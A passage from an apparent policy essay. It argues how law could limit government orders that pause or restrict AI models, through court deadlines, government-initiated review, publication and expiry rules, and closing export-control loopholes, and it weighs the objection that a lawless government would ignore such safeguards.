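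The government withdrew the June order after 18 days. The court deadline would have ended a bad order like it about eight days sooner, and expiry only four days sooner. But the deadlines have to be this short to have any effect. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied *Freedman* to customs officers who seize obscene material, and gave the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. On that timetable, the June order would have ended long before a judge ruled.

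Requiring the government to go to court would also have helped. The challenge to the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech (The Next Web, 2026). A developer that needs officials to approve its next model has good reason to negotiate quietly instead of suing them. Under the *Freedman* rule, the developer doesn't have to decide whether to sue, because the government has to start the case. Customers should be allowed to take part in the case, since they lose access to the answers.

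Damages for retaliation would probably have made no difference, because nobody has shown that the June order was retaliation. Requiring other departments to agree beforehand might have stopped a weak order. But if criminals were about to use the model against hospitals, spending a weekend in meetings would have been a serious mistake. Advance notice, a full hearing and a board vote would also cause delay, so the government should need them to extend a restriction beyond the first few days, but not to impose an emergency pause.

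None of this would help if the Commerce Department could still send the same letter under export law. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for agency decisions and from the usual law on challenging them in court. This is why the redrafted clause's ban on using other national security laws matters.

### A government that ignores the law

Some people will object that a government willing to ignore the law will ignore these safeguards too. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports that objection, because Hegseth skipped required steps and still won in one court.

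But few governments ignore every law. The same Pentagon stopped defending parts of its case once it had to argue before a judge. Officials often break a rule when they expect to get away with it but obey when a judge tells them to stop, so it matters a great deal how soon the judge rules.

Some safeguards also work without the government's cooperation. An official who has to publish an order can fail to do so. But if the law makes an unpublished order void after 24 hours, the company can turn its model back on, and an official who wants the company punished has to persuade a court. Similarly, under the US Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number. Expiry dates work in the same way, because the order ends unless somebody renews it.

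A company might still be too afraid to use these rights. The government could cancel its contracts, investigate its taxes or refuse visas to its staff, and a law about AI models can't prevent all of that. Employees, customers and competitors can resist more easily if a published rule makes it clear that an official is acting illegally, but some of them will be afraid too.

No safeguard in an AI law would stop a government that openly defied the courts, but such a government could seize a company's servers without any AI law. The objection is therefore a weak argument against writing safeguards, but a fairly strong one against relying on them to make a broad power safe. A lawless government that inherited a licensing agency would get trained staff, a list of every frontier model, and companies used to asking permission. It would get much less from a law that only let officials block help with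 a few kinds of weapon.
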